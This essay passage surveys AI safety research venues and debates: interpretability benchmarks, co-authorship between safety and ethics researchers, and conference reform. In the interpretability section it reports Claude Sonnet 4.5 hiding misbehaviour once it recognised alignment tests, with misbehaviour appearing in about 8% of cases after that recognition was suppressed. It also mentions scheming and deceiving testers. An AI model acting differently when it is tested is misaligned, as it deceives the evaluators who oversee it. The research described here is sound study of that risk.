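The field also has a candidate for a standard test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes any benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important". Its own benchmark gives high scores to methods that locate the parts of a network responsible for a task and confirm their role by changing them.

One half of the benchmark concerns circuits, small sets of connected parts that do most of the work on a task. For example, a language model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave someone an apple. It should name Mary. A method proposes a circuit that might be responsible, and the test then replaces the activity everywhere else in the network with activity from a different input. If the circuit is the right one, the model should still answer much as before. The score is called faithfulness:

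*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full network) − *m*(empty))

Here *m* measures how much higher the model scores the right answer than the alternative, and "empty" means the test has replaced every part. If *m* is 5 for the full network, 1 for the empty one and 4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75.

Researchers had been using this measure for two purposes. Some wanted to find the parts that help a model answer correctly, while others wanted every part with a strong effect, including those that make the answer worse. Suppose a circuit leaves out some of the parts that make the answer worse, and *m* rises to 6. Its faithfulness is then 1.25, which is good for the first purpose but bad for the second, because the circuit no longer behaves like the model. Mueller and colleagues created a separate score for each purpose. This consolidation made the two groups' results comparable and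 left both framings open.

They also guarded against overfitting, a common weakness of early benchmarks. Interpretability researchers had studied two of the four tasks heavily and mostly neglected the other two, so the mix helps show whether a method works beyond familiar examples. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

The people who built the benchmark, MIB, also help run the venues. Atticus Geiger co-organised the 2024 workshop, Iván Arcuschin co-wrote the proposal for the 2026 one, and Yonatan Belinkov was a founder of BlackboxNLP. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a contest that BlackboxNLP held on the benchmark that year. If MIB becomes the standard, that contest will be part of the reason, although the benchmark was public about seven months before the workshop met.

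### How much to understand

Sparse autoencoders translate a network's internal activity into a small number of features that people may be able to interpret. They became the field's most fashionable tool after Anthropic published promising results in 2023. In MIB's most awkward result, Mueller and colleagues found that these features were no better than the network's own neurons for locating a given concept.

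Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached a similar conclusion in a different way. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed a network's activity from only a few features. The team says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this measure slowed its work, because nobody knew what a lower but non-zero error meant in practice. The technique had spread from a company's paper before the first workshop, so the workshop cannot have started the fashion. The team also dropped the measure quickly once it proved uninformative, rather than becoming locked into it.

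The team now recommends choosing a practical task with a checkable result and trying the simplest method first. Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on the company's alignment tests because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition by adjusting the model's internal activity, misbehaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The best adjustment came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

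Others think that interpretability should still aim to understand networks completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an OpenAI researcher, giving a personal opinion, argues that such work has been finding circuits that are both simpler and more faithful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if researchers have to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, projects will survive by passing this test, whether or not they produce any understanding. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges a version of this risk, warning that a lie detector could score perfectly on a test by catching only models that openly admit to lying.

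Nanda presented the new approach at a FAR.AI event on 1 December in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). He leads the team and had signed the workshop's call for papers that July. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno then designed the third workshop, planned for ICML in Seoul in July 2026, to encourage debate between the pragmatic and ambitious camps. The workshop took up this disagreement faster than FAccT corrected itself, and the question is more central to its field than anything known from ControlConf's programme. But Nanda's team changed its mind because of its own experiments, and the workshop gave the dispute a public forum after researchers at two large companies had already taken different sides.

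### Meetings for theory and for AI welfare

Researchers in mathematical alignment theory look for general results about how agents learn, form goals and model the world. The field's main conference, ILIAD, first met for several days in Berkeley in 2024 and again in 2025. People apply to attend, and attendees can propose and lead their own sessions. The organisers therefore have much more control over who comes than over what attendees discuss. This makes it harder for the organisers to impose a framing, but a field can stay scattered if everyone leads a session on their own theory.

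A workshop on statistical physics and AI safety has taken the opposite approach. According to *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*, the organisers built the second meeting around a single agenda that they had been developing for a year. The agenda aims at statistical guarantees about what a model can do and how it might fail. This focus gives a small group the critical mass that is sometimes needed in Kitcher's model, though critics of the agenda would have less reason to attend.

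Neither meeting has a benchmark comparable to MIB. Mathematicians can check a proof without a benchmark, but the main dispute about this kind of work is whether its assumptions describe the systems companies build, and a proof cannot settle that.

Researchers in the youngest of these fields study whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Kathleen Finlinson of Eleos Research spoke at the first ControlConf, and Eleos held a conference on AI consciousness and welfare in Berkeley in November 2025. People disagree about whether the field has anything to study. In August 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued that studying the welfare of AI models is premature and dangerous, partly because it could encourage people to believe that the models are conscious.

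An early benchmark would be riskier here than in interpretability. Interpretability researchers can change a circuit and see whether the model's answer changes. Researchers can't check a test for consciousness in a similar way, because they don't know of any AI system whether it is conscious. A benchmark that scored what models say about their feelings would also be easy to manipulate, since a company can train a model to say almost anything. A conference would help the field by declining to endorse any test for several years.

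### Who writes with whom

These venues all belong to the side of AI research concerned with the risks of powerful future systems. FAccT belongs to another side, usually called AI ethics, which studies accountability and the harms that AI already causes, such as bias. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how often researchers from the two sides work together.

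They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, ICML, FAccT and SaTML. They used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords to select papers, and had a language model check the results. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. To study collaboration, they kept only the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers.

In this group, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. The published percentages imply that, of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 were between two ethics researchers and 17 were between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. If everyone had kept the same number of collaborators but paired up regardless of side, about 51 of the 100 would have been between people on the same side.

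The separation is real, but the method exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller labelled researchers by the keywords in their papers, so two people who write a safety paper together both move towards the safety label. Someone with a purely safety record cannot have written any of these papers with someone whose record is purely ethics, because a joint paper's keywords count towards both records. To check that the result was not due to chance, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels among the researchers. This breaks the link between labels and papers, so the test cannot show how much of the 83.1% comes from that link. Half of the 4,564 researchers had keywords from both sides in their record, which does not suggest two completely separate communities.

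The other measures show a smaller gap. Only 16.9% of pairs with one person from each side were connected through five or fewer steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the sides, compared with 52.9% under shuffled labels. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few researchers having very many co-authors, although Roytburg and Miller conclude from it that contact depends on a few crucial people. They also find that the top group's share falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected people. This happens with shuffled labels too, since those 100 include the whole top group.

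### Whether separate venues caused the split

Safety and ethics research started from different ideas, before either had much of a venue. Roytburg and Miller trace safety research to philosophical arguments about superintelligence, and ethics research to social theory and the study of technology in society. Their data begin in 2020, two years after the first FAT* conference, so they cannot show whether collaboration fell after the conferences began. The data also leave out unpublished workshop papers and forum posts, where much early interpretability research appeared.

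Venues could still have widened the gap. FAccT's rule against work on purely hypothetical problems gives its reviewers a reason to reject research on future AI systems. The political scientists who missed their conference because of Hurricane Isaac later wrote fewer papers with other people on the programme, so years of attending different meetings could plausibly have a larger effect. However, both sides submit to NeurIPS and ICML, and the same data could be used to check whether people there are just as unlikely to collaborate across the divide. If they are, separate venues cannot be the main cause.

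Another division suggests that sharing a conference is not enough to unite a field. In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) argue that alignment research is deeply split between people who test a model's behaviour and people who study its internal workings. Both groups publish at the same big conferences. Reis and La Cava rely on a handful of remarks from other papers rather than a measurement, but they describe the same complaints about separate vocabularies and poor communication.

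Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about research with human participants, such as interviews and experiments. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value such research less and to collaborate across disciplines less often. The main obstacles were time, funding and access to participants, though many researchers also described pressure from mentors and institutions. The study recruited mostly through a conference for both communities, so it probably missed the most isolated researchers.

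### The worry about uniform thinking

A well-known criticism of the safety community focuses on activities other than its conferences. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a 2024 ethnography of the community, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They argue that the community's efforts to recruit people and to produce knowledge reinforce each other. Bo and colleagues cite this work among criticisms that close ties to effective altruism and related movements made safety researchers think alike and excluded outsiders.

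The history of mechanistic interpretability gives this some support. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe grants from sympathetic charities, a training programme that became a main way into the field, and student societies that discussed existential risk over free meals. People who entered this way had probably accepted much of the field's view of the problem before they submitted anything to a workshop, so an organiser who invited more critics to speak would reach them late.

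There are several replies to this criticism. Bo and colleagues say that safety research has since broadened, partly in response to it, to include technical work on governance and the safety of whole systems. Safety researchers also disagree in public about basic strategy, as Wentworth and Shlegeris did over control and as the two interpretability camps do now. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* hoped interpretability researchers would diversify their approaches, for much the same reason that Kitcher's chemists should not all use one method.

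These replies answer only part of the criticism. Wentworth, Shlegeris and Nanda disagree about how to prevent a disaster, but they all think advanced AI could cause one. People who study a danger mostly take it seriously, so this agreement is not evidence of error, but it does make the community unlikely to discover by itself that it has overestimated the danger.

People who reject the usual definition of alignment can also start their own meeting. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026) object in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* that researchers treat alignment as a one-way process in which AI adapts to people. Their 2025 ICLR workshop on how people and AI adapt to each other received more than 100 submissions, and they planned another for the CHI conference in April 2026. No single organiser can control what alignment means when new workshops can so easily attract this many submissions.

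### Separate tracks or shared ones

In June 2026 three researchers argued that the different meanings of alignment are sometimes incompatible. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three aims:

- Task reliability: the system does what its developers or users want.
- Social judiciousness: its use does not create or worsen harmful trends in society.
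- Takeover avoidance: it does not pursue undesirable goals of its own in the real world.

A recommendation system that maximises clicks may be perfectly reliable and still leave people addicted or polarised. A harder example is research on making language models state fewer falsehoods. Someone concerned about misinformation will welcome it, but someone concerned about an AI takeover may object that a model with a more accurate picture of its situation is better able to deceive the people testing it.

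Jha and colleagues concede that some work, such as removing dangerous material from training data, can serve all three aims. They have not measured how often the aims conflict, so the conflict is plausible but rests on a few good examples. They suggest experiments that would measure it, such as checking whether methods that reduce falsehoods also make a model better at scheming.

They recommend that major conferences give the different kinds of alignment separate submission tracks, each with its own reviewers. They cite the co-authorship study in support, but mistakenly describe it as a study of citations. Roytburg and Miller drew nearly the opposite conclusion from their own result. They want joint tracks, reviewers from both sides, and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. They also want shared benchmarks, such as one that tests whether a model both resists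 jailbreaks and treats social groups equally.

Separate reviewers for each track would stop someone who considers an AI takeover absurd from rejecting a competent paper on how to prevent one, and would protect critical social research from reviewers who expect a table of scores. But reviewers who share an author's assumptions are less likely to question them. If robustness papers in 2017 had gone only to specialists in norm-bounded defences, reviewers would have had little reason to ask about real attackers. Separate tracks would also require boundaries between categories that are still changing, and Jha and colleagues warn against treating their three aims as the only ones.

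Shared tracks would expose authors to those questions and might create the collaborations that the co-authorship study found lacking, but they could not reconcile incompatible aims. If a benchmark combined jailbreaks and fairness in one score, its designers would have to choose how to weight them, and researchers would then inherit that choice as a technical standard. Reporting two scores, as MIB does for its two kinds of faithfulness, would avoid this. A conference could similarly compromise by giving each paper two specialist reviewers and one from another track.

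### A place for refutations

In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed another reform, a "Refutations and Critiques" track at machine learning conferences. They argue that reviewers inevitably accept some wrong or misleading papers, and that conferences have no reliable way to correct them afterwards. The track would make it respectable to show that an earlier paper is wrong.

Alignment research appears to need such checks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study. Nine discussed their own limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. Only one person judged the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. The results still suggest that authors have learned to admit weaknesses but that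 few people go on to test them.

A refutations track would help most with ordinary refutations, such as a finding that a method works half as well as reported, because a conference that rewards novelty is less likely to accept them. In adversarial robustness, Athalye and colleagues won a best paper award at ICML for breaking seven defences from ICLR, so a spectacular refutation does not need a special track. The track would also be most useful where claims are precise enough to disprove.

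It would do much less to correct a badly chosen problem. Gilmer and colleagues published their objections to the norm-bounded game in 2018, and Ding and colleagues published theirs to the Adult dataset at NeurIPS in 2021, but researchers kept using both tests because their earlier results depended on them. A track that also rewarded usable replacements, or paid someone to recompute old results on a new dataset, would address that dependence more directly.

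### When AI systems do the research

AI agents can now do some alignment research themselves, and they do it best when someone has already defined how to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues report that agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

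Agents are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, also from August, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers estimated that people would agree 77% of the time. Newer models have not clearly improved on this. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

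Together these results make an early benchmark more consequential. Suppose a young field has ten papers on each of two framings, and only one framing has a benchmark that scores work automatically. If agents add 200 papers on that framing, its share rises from 50% to 95% before anybody has compared the two. In the urn model, its expected share then stays at 95%. The neglected framing may be the more important one, since the slop that Wentworth fears most is among the problems that are hard to score.

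Training models to do better on *TASTE* might not solve this. The test measures agreement with today's experts, so a model with a perfect score would reproduce their preferences, including any the field should abandon. The experts also disagree often enough that there may be no single correct ranking.

Automation could also make it easier to abandon a bad benchmark. Agents could rerun many older fairness methods on the newer census data, wherever the code is available, and remove much of Adult's advantage from its long record of results. They could attack every new defence as thoroughly as Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen, or attempt the replications that Navaie could not find. These are well-defined tasks with checkable results, which current agents handle well. Someone still has to decide when a benchmark is no longer good enough, and the evidence in *TASTE* suggests that people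 should make that decision for now.
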